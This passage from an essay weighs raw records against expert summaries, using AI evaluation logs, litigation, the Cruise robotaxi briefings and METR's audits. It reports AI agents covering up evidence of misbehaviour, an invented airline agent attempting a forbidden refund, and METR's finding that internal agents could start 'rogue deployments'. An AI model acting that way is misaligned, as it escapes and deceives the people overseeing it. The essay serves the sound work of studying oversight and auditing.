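The magistrate judge, Ona Wang, accepted that the privacy concerns were sincere but ordered OpenAI in November 2025 to produce the whole sample. Press Gazette quotes her reasoning that even conversations unrelated to the publishers were relevant to OpenAI's own defences. OpenAI relies on fair use, the doctrine that permits some copying without a licence, which depends partly on the effect on the market for the original work. If the company wants to argue that people mostly use ChatGPT for things unrelated to news articles, those conversations are its evidence, and the publishers are entitled to test it. Lee adds that such logs could show whether the chatbot's answers compete with the publishers' work.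 An n-gram search would miss an answer that paraphrased an article well enough to save the user a visit to the newspaper's site.

ABA Journal's *ChatGPT creator must turn over 20M chat logs in copyright litigation* reports that District Judge Sidney Stein affirmed the order. He held that Wang had adequately balanced privacy against relevance, given the reduced sample, the removal of identifying details and a protective order that restricts how the parties may use the material. He also found no authority that required her to choose the least burdensome method. Data Privacy and Security Insider's *When Chats Become Evidence* (2026) concludes that an offer to run a search and report the results shifts control to whoever runs the search. The other side can't check that the search was complete or use the data to test its own ideas.

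The logs then helped OpenAI, which had tried to withhold most of them. OpenAI says in its *Memorandum of Points and Authorities in Support of Motion for Summary Judgment* (2026), filed in September, that its expert found only 24 conversations in the 20 million that reproduced the publishers' text word for word, a rate of 0.00012%. The publishers' own experts reported rates between 0.000002% and 0.00011%. If OpenAI alone had searched the logs, it might well have found the same 24 conversations, but the publishers could have blamed the low number on its search. That objection is hard to make now that their own experts have searched the same conversations and found no more.

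Access to every record in a sample does not end disputes about selection, because somebody still had to choose the sample and decide what to keep. The publishers picked the 20 million conversations, but from a list that OpenAI supplied. In March 2026 Wang ordered the company to produce another 88 million, dating from before it installed a filter to stop ChatGPT reproducing protected text, according to Bloomberg Law's *New York Times Wins Bid for OpenAI President's Diary in IP Suit* (2026). In July the News Plaintiffs (2026) asked for sanctions, alleging that OpenAI had misdescribed the searchable logs it already held and had deleted or compressed billions of conversations. OpenAI denies violating any preservation order or misrepresenting its ability to search. According to Moreno's *OpenAI Fights Sanctions Bid In News Copyright MDL* (2026), the sanctions could stop the company from relying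 on the sample that the publishers had fought to obtain. The motion was still pending in September.

### The Tesla crash data

In *Benavides v. Tesla*, the plaintiffs spent years trying to get a record that Tesla said it did not have. In April 2019, George McGee was driving a Tesla Model S through Key Largo, Florida, with its Autopilot driver-assistance system on, when he bent down to look for his phone. The car went through an intersection at about 62 miles an hour and hit a parked truck, killing 22-year-old Naibel Benavides Leon and severely injuring her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo.

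Thadani and Siddiqui report in *Tesla said it didn't have key data in a fatal crash* that, immediately after the crash, the car sent Tesla a "collision snapshot" of what its cameras had detected, then marked its own copy for deletion. Two months later, a police investigator took the car's computers to a Tesla service centre, where a technician told him the data was corrupted. In 2024 the plaintiffs recovered the computers from the police and hired a hacker known as greentheonly. Tesla suggested switching on the Autopilot unit to see what it held, but the hacker objected because the unit might start updating its software and destroy the file. He worked from a forensic copy instead and found the key data within minutes, along with confirmation that Tesla had received the snapshot. Tesla later said in court that the data had been on its servers all along. Its lawyer called the company's handling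 of the data clumsy but denied any impropriety.

The jury watched an annotated video that the hacker had made from the data. It showed the car detecting a vehicle about 170 feet ahead and then a pedestrian at about 116 feet, while planning a path straight through the truck. The recovered record settled what the car had detected, but the two sides still disagreed about who was to blame. Tesla's lawyer told the jury that McGee would have had plenty of time to react if he had been watching the road. The plaintiffs' lawyer said that the car had failed to warn McGee that the road was ending. At 62 miles an hour, the car would cover those distances in about 1.9 and 1.3 seconds, which seems to weaken Tesla's argument, though an attentive driver might have noticed the end of the road well before the software detected anything.

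In August 2025 the jury found Tesla 33% responsible and McGee 67%, and Tesla had to pay about $243 million. Marquette Law School's *Jury Awards $242 Million in First Verdict Against Tesla* notes that $200 million of this was punitive damages and that the jury had heard suggestions that Tesla deleted data. Judge Beth Bloom found insufficient evidence that Tesla had withheld the snapshot on purpose, but she made it pay the plaintiffs' data recovery costs. A person familiar with Tesla's thinking told Thadani and Siddiqui that the dispute over access had probably affected the verdict significantly. The jurors may therefore have reacted to the years without the data as much as to anything in the snapshot.

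Bloom refused to overturn the verdict in February 2026, saying that the evidence "more than supports" it (Insurance Journal, 2026). Tesla has appealed. On 9 November 2026 it was urging the Eleventh Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers Florida, to vacate the award, arguing that McGee's recklessness, not a defect in the car, caused the crash (Curley, 2026, *Tesla Asks 11th Circ. To Vacate $243M Fatal Crash Verdict*).

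### Who did the reading

None of these discoveries came from a director, judge or juror reading a record alone. The τ-Bench study covered at least 3,250 transcripts (13 models attempted each of 50 tasks at least five times), and the first clue was a pattern of failures across agents that no single transcript could have revealed. Evaluation specialists found the missing survey answer. Experts for both sides searched the ChatGPT logs, and the judge received their figures in briefs.

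The Tesla jurors came closest to seeing a raw record, and it was useful that they could compare the video with what each lawyer said about it. But a specialist had built and labelled that video from a file the jurors could not have opened. Viewers can also miss the part of a recording that matters, as regulators did when the robotaxi company Cruise briefed them on a crash in 2023.

Every practical way of reading a large log leaves things out, just as every summary does, which weakens the argument about selection. The publishers' experts had to decide what counted as a copied passage, and Kirgis and colleagues told their AI readers to ignore successful runs. A director who received all 40 of the airline's transcripts would also be making a selection if she got tired and stopped after the sixth.

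Decision-makers need access to the raw record even when the summariser has no motive to mislead, though worry about motives is often justified. The faults in τ-Bench lowered the scores of companies that would have preferred to report higher ones. The plaintiffs suing Tesla needed the data even though Bloom did not find that the company had acted on purpose.

Only the premise about catching errors holds up, with qualifications. An outsider can sometimes show that a conclusion is right or wrong without seeing the record behind it. METR, for example, judged the risk from Opus 4.6 largely on outside evidence. But someone has to see the record to catch a mistake about what it contains. No test of the model could have revealed that an employee had failed to answer a question.

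Someone other than the decision-maker can check the raw log. She needs the skill to read it, enough time, and permission to search it as she chooses. It also helps if she has a reason to hope the summary is wrong. U.S. federal courts already separate checking from deciding under Federal Rule of Evidence 1006, which lets a jury work from a summary as long as the other side can examine the originals.

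## The case for giving decision-makers only expert readings

If someone else can check the log, the decision-maker may be better off never opening it. On this view, a director or official should base her decision on a specialist's account written for that purpose. In the strict version, the specialist who wrote the account also keeps the log.

The argument starts from the fact that records need interpretation. A layperson who sees "Error 504" in the airline's run 17 may not understand why it matters. A reader who wrongly thinks she has understood is more dangerous than one who is puzzled and knows she needs help. For example, a director who reads the line "A refund would close the case" might tell her colleagues that the agent schemes against its employer, while a specialist who has read thousands of such runs might know that models often write down options they then reject.

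A two-page expert reading also avoids several problems with giving decision-makers the full record. An evaluation log can be too long for any board to read, and some records cannot circulate because of what they contain. The ChatGPT logs described users' medical and financial troubles. The log of a successful hacking or biology test may contain working instructions. Anthropic redacted evidence from a METR assessment because it thought publication could speed up other developers.

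### The Cruise briefings

The best real example of a record presented without explanation comes from Cruise, a robotaxi company that General Motors then owned. On the evening of 2 October 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian, threw her into the path of a driverless Cruise car and fled. The Cruise car hit her and stopped. Its software had wrongly classified the collision as a side impact, so the car then tried to pull over and dragged her about 20 feet.

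The next morning Cruise briefed several public bodies. The law firm Quinn Emanuel later investigated those briefings for Cruise and General Motors, and Cruise (2024) filed the firm's report with the California Public Utilities Commission. The investigators reviewed more than 205,000 documents and interviewed 88 current and former staff and contractors. They did not interview the officials Cruise had briefed, so their account of the briefings comes mostly from Cruise's side.

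Cruise had a 45-second video from nine of the car's cameras that showed the dragging, and more than 100 employees knew about it before the briefings began. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal road safety regulator, had asked in advance how the car behaved after the impact. When the Cruise team met to prepare, a deputy general counsel called the car's second movement the "biggest issue", according to a colleague's notes. The team planned to play the video, let it "speak for itself", and use a drafted answer only if the officials raised the movement.

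An engineer played the video over his home internet connection, and the picture kept freezing or going blank. At least two people recalled that he once paused it just after the first impact to take questions and did not resume it. Nobody from Cruise mentioned the dragging. At the end, two of the regulators thanked the company and said a video was worth a thousand words.

The briefing for California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) half an hour later went no better. Most of the Cruise staff present believed they had played the full video, though with interruptions. The DMV maintained that the footage it saw ended when the car first stopped. Some Cruise staff recalled officials looking away in shock. Two remembered the engineer saying that the car had entered a "minimal risk condition", the regulatory term for a safe, controlled stop. The investigators observed that hardly anyone would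 have understood from that phrase that a woman was under the car.

Even people who saw the footage could miss the dragging, which was the crucial part. A Cruise vice president who had watched it with the mayor's transport adviser that morning told the investigators that she saw the car move again but did not notice the dragging. Two people familiar with the video also called the dragging easy to miss, according to Insurance Journal's *GM's Cruise Owns Up to Robotaxi Mess in Hopes of Returning* (2024).

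The investigators called it "fundamentally flawed" to think that showing a video of a serious accident relieves a company of explaining what happened. They thought Cruise should have pointed out the dragging even if the video had played perfectly. They blamed poor leadership and a fixation on correcting news reports that held the Cruise car responsible for the first collision. They did not find that anyone had set out to deceive the regulators. Cruise accepted their conclusions.

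The DMV had already suspended the company's driverless permits on 24 October 2023. Financial penalties followed:

| Authority | Amount | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| California Public Utilities Commission | $112,500 | Withholding information for 15 days, at $7,500 a day |
| NHTSA | $1.5 million | Incomplete written crash reports |
| Federal prosecutors | $500,000 | Giving NHTSA a false record |

The first figure comes from Claims Journal (2024) and the second from NHTSA. The third was part of an agreement under which prosecutors held off on a criminal charge for three years, according to *Cruise Admits To Submitting A False Report To Influence A Federal Investigation* (U.S. Attorney's Office, Northern District of California).

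Supporters of expert readings could make more of the fact that the two largest penalties were for written reports. NHTSA requires a written description of what happened before, during and after a crash. A paralegal who did not know about the dragging drafted Cruise's first report and sent it for approval to several colleagues, including the lawyer who had called the second movement the biggest issue, but nobody added the dragging. Because Cruise had given a written account, prosecutors could point to what was missing and call the account false. It is much harder to hold a company to a video it played without comment. Requiring an expert reading makes someone answerable for saying what the record shows.

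But the same case also contains evidence against keeping the record from officials. At 3:30 that afternoon, Cruise showed the video to San Francisco's transport agency, police and fire department. This time it played properly, up to six times. A fire official asked whether the car had stopped and then moved again, and one of the officials asked whether it was moving with the woman underneath. Cruise said yes. One Cruise employee, also seeing the video for the first time, found the second movement "very obvious". These viewers needed a working connection and several viewings, but not an expert, to see what had happened.

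NHTSA also discovered by watching the video that the written reports were incomplete. Cruise had sent the agency the video at 1:40 p.m. on 3 October, about an hour before filing the first report. An official with only Cruise's written reports would have learned nothing about the dragging from that one or from the next, filed a week later. The briefings show that someone who knows a record should point out what matters in it, but not that the people being briefed should go without the record.

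### What 1,350 people saw in a police chase

The US Supreme Court also treated a video as needing no interpretation in *Scott v. Harris* (2007). Victor Harris had refused to stop for speeding on a Georgia road in 2001, and after a chase of several miles an officer, Timothy Scott, deliberately rammed his car. The crash paralysed Harris, who then sued. Eight of the nine justices watched the police footage and concluded that no reasonable jury could side with him. The ninth, Justice Stevens, thought the same footage supported Harris. Instead of arguing with his reading, the majority posted the video on the Court's website and invited the public to watch it.

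Kahan, Hoffman and Braman (2009), in *Whose Eyes Are You Going to Believe?*, took up the invitation by recruiting about 1,350 American adults from an online panel of some 40,000 and asking them to imagine they were jurors. The participants read a list of facts that both sides accepted, including that Harris had been driving at 73 miles per hour in a 55 zone and that Scott knew the ramming could kill him. They then watched about six minutes of footage and answered five questions about the danger, the blame and the use of force.

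Most participants agreed with the Court. About 75% thought the danger justified Scott's decision to ram the car, and 74% thought Harris was more at fault than the police. But 45% thought the chase itself was not worth the risk to the public. On a scale from 1 (strongly disagree) to 6 (strongly agree), white participants gave an average of 4.55 to the statement that the ramming was justified, and Black participants gave 3.51, almost exactly the midpoint. The size of that gap is uncertain because only about 6% of the sample, or roughly 80 people, was Black. Democrats, liberals and people with egalitarian values were also more sympathetic to Harris.

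Kahan and colleagues attribute these differences to motivated cognition, the tendency to see facts in a way that suits the values of one's own group. The experiment does not isolate that mechanism, because past experience with the police could produce much the same pattern, and the researchers expected it to play a part. They also found no support for Stevens's theory that his colleagues were too young to have learned to overtake on two-lane roads, since older participants saw no less danger in Harris's driving than younger ones.

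The result seems at first to support the case against showing people raw records. Eight justices considered the video unmistakable, but a substantial minority of ordinary viewers saw something else in it. A board watching a recording of an AI agent at work might split in the same way, with directors on each side sure that the other side had missed the obvious.

Whether an expert would have helped is less clear. Black and white participants differed less on whether Harris had put the public at great risk of death (4.42 against 5.03) than on whether the ramming was justified. An accident investigator could measure speeds and distances, which might narrow the disagreement about risk, but she has no special authority on whether catching a speeding driver is worth endangering other people. Similarly, a specialist can tell the airline's board that the agent attempted a forbidden refund, but the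 board has to decide how many such attempts it will tolerate.

The researchers mainly criticised the justices, who were professionals at weighing evidence, for treating their own view as the only reasonable one. They wanted the Court to recognise that other people saw the tape differently, and they thought a jury's deliberations would have given those people a chance to explain why. Giving decision-makers only expert readings would instead reduce the number of people interpreting the evidence.

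They also warn that their results do not predict a verdict, because real jurors would have heard the lawyers, seen other evidence and talked to one another. The choice of file also mattered, because the black-and-white version on the Court's website hid the colour of the traffic lights and turned street signs and the headlights of cars that had pulled over into vague flashes. The experiment used colour footage, which was closer to what the justices had watched.

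### Brain images and faulty AI advice

Lawyers and psychologists have long worried that scientific pictures persuade people who cannot evaluate them. If they do, a board should probably not see diagrams of a model's internal activity. Much of the worry comes from *Seeing Is Believing*, a 2008 study by the psychologists David McCabe and Alan Castel. Students read short articles about brain research, some of which contained bad reasoning. One claimed that watching television improves mathematical ability because both activities involve the same part of the brain. The students rated the reasoning a little higher when the article came with a brain image than when it came with a bar chart or no picture.

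The persuasive effect of brain images mostly disappeared when other researchers tried to replicate it. *On the (Non)Persuasive Power of a Brain Image* (Robert Michael and colleagues, 2013) reports ten replications with nearly 2,000 participants. When the results were combined with the original data, adding a brain image raised ratings by less than a tenth of a point on a four-point scale. Mock-jury experiments by Nicholas Schweitzer and colleagues (2011) also found that brain images affected verdicts no more than other neuroscientific evidence did. This research is therefore weak evidence for keeping diagrams from directors on the grounds that pictures dazzle them.

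The evidence that technical language sways people has been more consistent than the evidence that pictures do. In *The Seductive Allure of Neuroscience Explanations* (2008), Deena Weisberg and colleagues gave people good and bad explanations of psychological findings and added irrelevant statements about the brain to some of them. The additions made the bad explanations more satisfying to laypeople and to students taking a neuroscience course, but not to experts. Diego Fernandez-Duque and colleagues (2015) found a similar effect of irrelevant neuroscience, and brain images again did not increase it.

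This evidence supports the claim that experts judge technical explanations better than beginners do, and suggests that a short course won't close the gap. But it also poses a problem for giving decision-makers only expert readings, because those readings use technical language. A director who reads that "probes on the residual stream show no deceptive features" may find the sentence more convincing than she should, and she won't be able to tell.

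Experiments on doctors come closer to a board's situation when it receives AI evidence. In *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients*, Sarah Jabbour and colleagues (2023) gave 457 American clinicians descriptions of patients with acute respiratory failure, including chest X-rays, and asked them to judge whether pneumonia, heart failure or chronic lung disease was the cause. In some cases the clinicians also saw an AI model's prediction. The researchers had deliberately biased some of the models, for example by making one more likely to diagnose pneumonia in patients aged 80 or over. Half the clinicians also saw heat maps that explained the prediction by marking the parts of the X-ray that had influenced it.

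| What the clinicians saw | Change in accuracy from a baseline of 73.0% |
|---|---|
| Standard model, prediction only | +2.9 points |
| Standard model with heat map | +4.4 points |
| Biased model, prediction only | −11.3 points |
| Biased model with heat map | −9.1 points |

The heat maps should have let clinicians notice when a biased model was relying on the wrong area. They recovered only about two of the eleven points lost, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The clinicians were trained professionals, although few would have had much practice reading heat maps. A company director has less relevant expertise for reading an interpretability diagram.

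A small trial from 2025 suggests that general training in AI does not solve the problem. Ihsan Ayyub Qazi and colleagues, in *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, tested 44 doctors in Pakistan who had completed 20 hours of training in using AI. Each worked through six cases and could consult advice from a language model. For half the doctors, the researchers had planted errors in the advice on three of the cases. Those doctors averaged 73.3%, against 84.9% for the doctors whose advice had no planted errors.

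Both trials show how hard it is to catch a fault in someone else's reading, even with relevant evidence to hand. The clinicians in the American study could see the X-ray themselves, but did worse because they accepted a bad reading of it. If directors are just as trusting, a board that sees only expert readings will judge exactly as well as its experts do.

### Deferring to experts or learning from them

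Philosophers have disagreed about whether it is rational to accept an expert's word. John Hardwig's *Epistemic Dependence* (1985) argues that it can be. Suppose an engineer has good reasons to believe that an agent is safe, and a director has good reasons to believe that the engineer has them. On Hardwig's view, the director can rationally believe that the agent is safe, even though she lacks the engineer's evidence and might not understand it. She may even be less rational if she insists on working it out for herself, because her inquiry would be worse than the engineer's.

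He pointed out that scientists do the same. One of his examples was a physics paper with 99 authors, none of whom could have done the whole experiment or vouched for every part of it. Kirgis and colleagues, who want raw logs published, could hardly have checked every component of the agents they studied either, and like everyone who uses a complex record, they had to trust somebody.

Hardwig's argument depends on the director having good reasons to trust this particular engineer. When two engineers disagree, she needs a way to choose. Alvin Goldman, in *Experts: Which Ones Should You Trust?* (2001), listed five kinds of evidence that a novice could use, and the airline's lawsuit shows how much each would help a judge who has one expert counting 40 violations and another counting about 400:

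- **The arguments.** The judge may not follow the technical details, but she can notice if one expert answers the other's objections and the other does not reply.
- **Agreement among other experts.** This helps if the others examined the log themselves. Ten specialists who repeat the supplier's figure add nothing to it.
- **Credentials.** Other specialists can vouch for an expert's competence, if the field has reliable ways of certifying it.
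- **Interests and biases.** Both experts are working for a side, so this casts doubt on each of them.
- **Track record.** The judge can check past predictions without understanding how the expert made them, much as anyone can see whether an eclipse arrives on time.

Goldman was cautiously optimistic that novices can judge which experts to trust, but AI evaluation gives them little evidence for doing so. Staufer and colleagues found that evaluation reports seldom disclose conflicts of interest. Experts' track records are short, and they are hard to build when experts predict that a model will not cause a disaster.

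Scott Brewer was more pessimistic, arguing in *Scientific Expert Testimony and Intellectual Due Process* (1998) that judges and jurors without scientific training often cannot choose between competing scientific experts for good reasons. They fall back on credentials and demeanour, but both experts may have impressive degrees, and a witness can rehearse a confident manner. Brewer thought a decision reached this way was unfair to the losing party even if it was correct, because that party is entitled to a decision based on reasons rather than something close to luck. He suggested that the same person should understand the science and have the legal authority to decide. A company could move in that direction by putting a specialist on its board, though the other directors would understand no more than before.

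In *The Common Law Theory of Experts: Deference or Education?* (1993), Ronald Allen and Joseph Miller drew a different lesson from the same difficulty. They thought the judge or jury should reach a verdict through their own reasoning. An expert supports that process by teaching jurors enough to follow the evidence, but if she asks them to accept her conclusion, she takes over part of their job without having their authority. On this view, the supplier's expert should explain why she did not count a blocked refund as a violation, so that the jurors can decide whether she was right.

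Nobody can teach a jury machine learning in an afternoon, but this objection is weaker than it sounds, because many disputes about an evaluation depend on one or two points that a layperson can grasp. For example, the airline's and the supplier's experts disagree about whether a blocked refund counts, which a good teacher could explain in ten minutes with run 17 on the screen. But interpretability specialists themselves disagree about whether a deception detector measures deception, so a jury facing that question will have to defer to someone or admit that it doesn't know.

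To educate jurors, an expert also needs to show them the material. If she describes run 17 without showing it, they have to take her word for what happened as well as for what it means. Allen and Miller's view is therefore hard to reconcile with a rule that decision-makers may see only expert readings, but it fits well with having a specialist choose the few lines they see.

### What a board loses by deferring

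Expert readings are often partisan, and a decision-maker who sees only those readings cannot tell. In the airline's lawsuit, each expert reached the figure that suited her client. Both may be honest, since the definition of a violation leaves plenty of room for disagreement.

Even Quinn Emanuel's report on Cruise, which was harsh on the company, is open to this criticism. In *On Cruise's Crash (and Quinn's Report)*, the legal scholar Bryant Walker Smith noted that the firm's clients included General Motors as well as Cruise. The report quotes Cruise's internal messages at length but does not cover discussions inside General Motors, although it credits General Motors with urging Cruise to disclose the dragging in its third crash report. Smith also objected to the redactions in the accompanying engineering analysis, which hid even the number of exterior views the car's cameras could capture.

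Smith could see which passages were blacked out and ask what they said, but a summary doesn't mark what it leaves out. The airline specialist's paragraph about run 17 omitted the two-reply limit, and nothing in the paragraph showed the omission.

Those who favor deferring to experts can answer that a layperson with the full record would have missed the problem anyway, so withholding it does her no harm. Their best evidence is the study of American clinicians, in which heat maps that could have shown clinicians the model was biased barely helped them. If that result carries over to boards, giving directors the transcripts would mainly give them a false sense of having checked.

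The case for expert readings holds for records that take technical skill to read, but a summary can just as easily leave out something that anyone would notice in the record. San Francisco's officials needed no training in robotics to see a car move with a woman underneath it. It also took no expertise to see that the employee whose survey response Anthropic miscounted hadn't answered the question.

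The experiments also didn't test the central question of whether people decide better with a raw record or with only a human expert's reading of it. The police-chase study had no expert. The brain-image studies varied what accompanied an explanation, and every clinician in the hospital study saw the X-rays. The experiments show that people misread evidence on their own, which is a good reason to give them an expert, but not that people would do better with the expert alone. The results with biased models suggest what happens when the expert is wrong.

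Length, privacy and danger are better reasons than directors' lack of expertise for keeping a log from a board, because they apply however capable the directors are. They justify limiting who reads a record and how much of it anyone copies, but they don't require that the expert who interprets it be the only person who reads it. For example, Cruise might not have corrected its first two crash reports if NHTSA had not asked for the video.

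## The case for an expert reading with the record open to a second reader

A company may have good reasons to keep an evaluation log from its directors, but it can still open the log to a second specialist. On this view, a director reads only a short account of the log. She can rely on the account because the second specialist, who has the skill and access to prove it wrong, has had the chance to do so. Similarly, few shareholders want to see a company's ledgers, but they expect an auditor to have gone through them.

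The second reader may do some good before opening any files, because a specialist who knows that an outsider will look up a particular run has a reason to describe it carefully. Similarly, litigants bring original documents because a judge might exclude copies.

### Writing a reading that someone can check

Before anyone reads the log, the airline in the invented case should save all of it for the 40 runs, including the exact requests to the model, most of which Inspect does not store by default. It should immediately give the outside assessor a copy, or a digital fingerprint of the file, so that she can tell later if anyone has changed it. The agent should not be able to edit the log. An October 2026 post listed in METR's *Updates* warns that AI systems are starting to cover up evidence of misbehaviour, and recommends treating the tools that record those systems as critical to security.

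The airline's specialist then notes how she found each passage she quotes, for example by reading all 40 runs, drawing some at random or searching for the word "refund". If she used an AI reader, she should include the instructions she gave it, because an instruction to skip successful runs would have made it miss run 17. She attaches a run and step number to each factual statement and separates what the log contains from what she infers.

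The assessor needs the log itself, not a guided tour of it. She should be able to search it in her own way and copy it into her own tools. Ideally she forms a view before she sees the first specialist's account, which would otherwise tell her where to look. The two then compare notes, and the director hears about any disagreement that remains and anything that neither of them could see. The reading of the airline's tests might now look like this:

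> The automatic grader passed 38 of the agent's 40 runs. Two of us read all 40 separately. In run 17, step 3, the agent tried to pay a refund that the policy forbids, and a payment fault stopped it. We both count this as a failure and found no other attempts. The agent's reasoning at that step mentions the two-reply limit but not the customer's plea. The airline's specialist recommends retraining. The outside assessor would first repeat the test without the limit. The model's supplier has not shown either of us its system prompt.

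This takes the director perhaps half a minute longer to read than the original, and she learns from it that an instruction neither specialist has seen could be part of the explanation.

### What a clean sample proves

Two people can read 40 transcripts but not the 50,000 in the airline's lawsuit, so they have to take a sample. How they choose the sample determines what it can prove.

Suppose that a fraction *p* of the transcripts contain an incident, such as an attempt to pay a forbidden refund. A transcript drawn at random is clean with probability 1 − *p*, so the probability that *n* of them are all clean is

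(1 − *p*)^*n*.

The 95% upper bound is the value of *p* at which a completely clean sample would turn up only 5% of the time. Setting the expression equal to 0.05 gives

*p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*).

For 300 transcripts this comes to 0.0099, or about 1%. If incidents were more common than that, a reader would have had less than a 5% chance of finding none. Dividing three by the number of transcripts, which statisticians call the rule of three, gives almost the same answer.

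| Random transcripts, all clean | 95% upper bound on the incident rate | Reading time at ten minutes each |
|---|---|---|
| 40 | 7.2% | 7 hours |
| 300 | 1.0% | 50 hours |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 500 hours |

The supplier promised no more than one violation in a thousand runs, and 300 clean transcripts would be far too few to show that it kept that promise. A clean sample of 3,000 would be enough, but even if the supplier's expert is right that only 40 of the 50,000 runs contain a violation, a random sample of that size would be clean only about 9% of the time. The readers would usually find a few violations and have to calculate a bound on the violation rate from that count instead.

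If the supplier's expert hand-picks 300 clean transcripts to show the jury, the formula no longer applies, because it assumes that every transcript had the same chance of selection. Her selection proves only that at least 300 runs were clean. She could have found them in a log where the other 49,700 runs all contained forbidden refunds, an incident rate of 99.4%. Hand-picked excerpts can still prove that something happens. Run 17 shows that the agent will sometimes attempt a forbidden refund, regardless of how the airline found that run.

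A supplier could also cheat with random sampling by drawing several samples and reporting the cleanest. If the airline's expert is right that about 400 runs contain a violation, a random sample of 300 will still miss all of them about 9% of the time. A supplier that drew ten samples would have a 61% chance of getting at least one with no violations. It is safer for the second reader to draw the sample herself.

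The bound also assumes that the reader recognises every incident she reads. If she spots only half of them, 300 apparently clean transcripts support a bound of 2%. If she makes the grader's mistake and passes every refund that a technical fault stopped, she could read all 50,000 transcripts and still not know how common such refunds are. Even a reader who misses nothing learns only how the agent behaved in the tests, which may differ from how it treats real customers.

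### Audit cards and frontier AI auditing

A director also needs to know who the two readers were and what they could see. Staufer and colleagues propose that evaluators report this in an audit card, a structured description of an evaluation's circumstances. It covers who the evaluators were, what they tested and how, what access and resources they had, how they were selected and paid, and who reviewed their work. Evaluators should also justify their choices, state their assumptions and admit limitations. The card can name conditions under which the findings expire, such as substantial further training of the model.

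Staufer and colleagues examined 20 evaluation reports and scored how much they disclosed, from 0 (no information) to 2 (a comprehensive account). The reports averaged 1.25 for what the evaluators tested and 1.15 for how they tested it, but only 0.35 for access and resources and 0.15 for how the evaluators were chosen and paid. Because the scores measure disclosure rather than quality, a report with no independent review could get full marks for that item if it disclosed this and explained why. An audit card would therefore help a director decide how far to trust the airline's specialist, but it would not show that the specialist had misread run 17.

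In a more ambitious proposal, *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) call for outside auditors to use confidential information to verify the safety and security claims of the companies that build the most capable models. They think publishing everything would not be enough, because many details are legitimately secret and take expertise to interpret. Auditors would give the full report to the company's board and executives, and in some cases to regulators, while the public would get a summary or a redacted version. Several contributors work at METR and Apollo Research, which already do this kind of assessment and could expect more of it if companies adopted the proposal.

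The proposal sorts audits into four AI Assurance Levels by how much the auditor has to take on trust. At the first level, which Brundage and colleagues regard as the peak of current practice, auditors rely heavily on what the company tells them. At the second, they see more confidential material, rely less on the company's statements and examine the company as a whole. Auditors could rule out significant deception by the company only at the fourth level, and neither the third nor the fourth is feasible yet. Brundage and colleagues recommend the first level as a baseline and the second as a near-term goal for the leading developers.

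Access would vary with the level and the sensitivity of the material. A company might show some records only to part of the audit team, on its own premises and under a strict confidentiality agreement. For material too sensitive to share at all, Brundage and colleagues suggest that an AI system could analyse or summarise it for the auditors. That might be the best option, but the second reader would then rely on the system's output instead of the record, and she would need a way to check the system too.

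### METR's exercise with four companies

METR has come closest to putting the layered arrangement into practice at AI companies. It has reviewed Anthropic's safety reports since 2025, and its early reviews also checked the redactions. In October 2025, METR (2025) judged that Anthropic's redactions to a public report on sabotage risks were justified on balance and accurately marked. For a similar report on Claude Opus 4.6 the following March, METR (2026) received a draft of the company's internal review, answers to more than two dozen questions and five passages that Anthropic had cut from the public version. Members of the public could at least learn that an outsider had read the passages withheld from them.

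METR then tried the method on several companies at once. Between 16 February and 16 March 2026, it examined the risk that AI agents working inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI might act against their developers' wishes. According to METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, each company gave METR access to its most capable internal models, including their raw reasoning text, and confidential information about how it used and monitored AI internally. METR wrote a private report for each company and then a public report. Each company decided what confidential information METR could disclose, but none had the right to veto the public report. METR concluded that the agents could plausibly have started small "rogue deployments", in which AI agents run without human knowledge or permission, but could not have made them highly robust against security measures.

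The public report opens with a redaction statement, in which an outside reviewer states whether the company withheld material that the conclusions depend on. METR stated that, apart from exceptions noted in its report, the companies had redacted nothing important to its conclusions. Such a statement helps a director or regulator tell whether the redactions cover only trade secrets or also the reasons behind the conclusions. But METR decided what counted as important, a judgement it describes as subjective. The companies also removed a number of interesting details that supported METR's main claims, and METR did not mention each removal because it did not think they affected the conclusions enough.

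Until a company approved the use of its confidential information, it could leave the exercise without public notice. Readers of the public report therefore can't tell whether a fifth company took part and dropped out after seeing an unflattering draft. The 300 hand-picked transcripts had the same problem, with runs selected instead of companies. The findings about the four named companies may be accurate, but they can't show that companies in general are equally safe.

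METR also acknowledged that its need for good relations with the companies affected its work. This was partly why it offered the silent exit and set a fairly high bar for contesting redactions. It sometimes left out an unflattering claim that was neither solidly defensible nor very relevant to its assessment, and it tried not to invite comparisons between companies. METR stands by its conclusions, and a cautious editor might have cut the same claims for lack of evidence. But an outsider can't check whether METR cut a particular claim for that reason or to protect its relations with a company.

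### The redacted assessment of Anthropic

In November 2026 METR published two reports on how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. The first, *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), checked the company's August Risk Report against a private version and other internal data. It agreed that the catastrophic risk from the company's July models was low, but found it plausible that those models had already crossed the early warning threshold. According to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*, METR also found that the public report understated the acceleration at the time. Someone who read only Anthropic's published account would have underestimated the pace of its research, and correcting that required a reader with access to the confidential material.

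The second report was METR's own estimate of the acceleration. METR's staff worked on it from 12 August to 29 October. They saw results for unreleased models, data on computing power and internal surveys, and conducted about 15 interviews. They concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, though a true figure of 1.3 or 3 times would not surprise them. They attributed about 80% of the current acceleration to the use of AI, again with great uncertainty, as Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports.

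Anthropic had the right to redact any non-public information. METR could disclose that the company had used this right and whether the findings depended on what it removed. The redaction statement in METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) is much less reassuring than the one from the spring. METR was free to publish its highest-level conclusions about risk, but Anthropic removed "a majority of the evidence we found most informative" for them. METR added a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss, and noted that some redactions were hard to describe without revealing their contents.

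According to METR, much of the hidden evidence had several plausible interpretations, and researchers at both METR and Anthropic were very unsure how to fit it together. Outsiders can't weigh this evidence themselves, compare it with evidence from elsewhere or reach their own conclusions. METR wrote that they must therefore rely on its judgement far more than would be ideal for a question this important.

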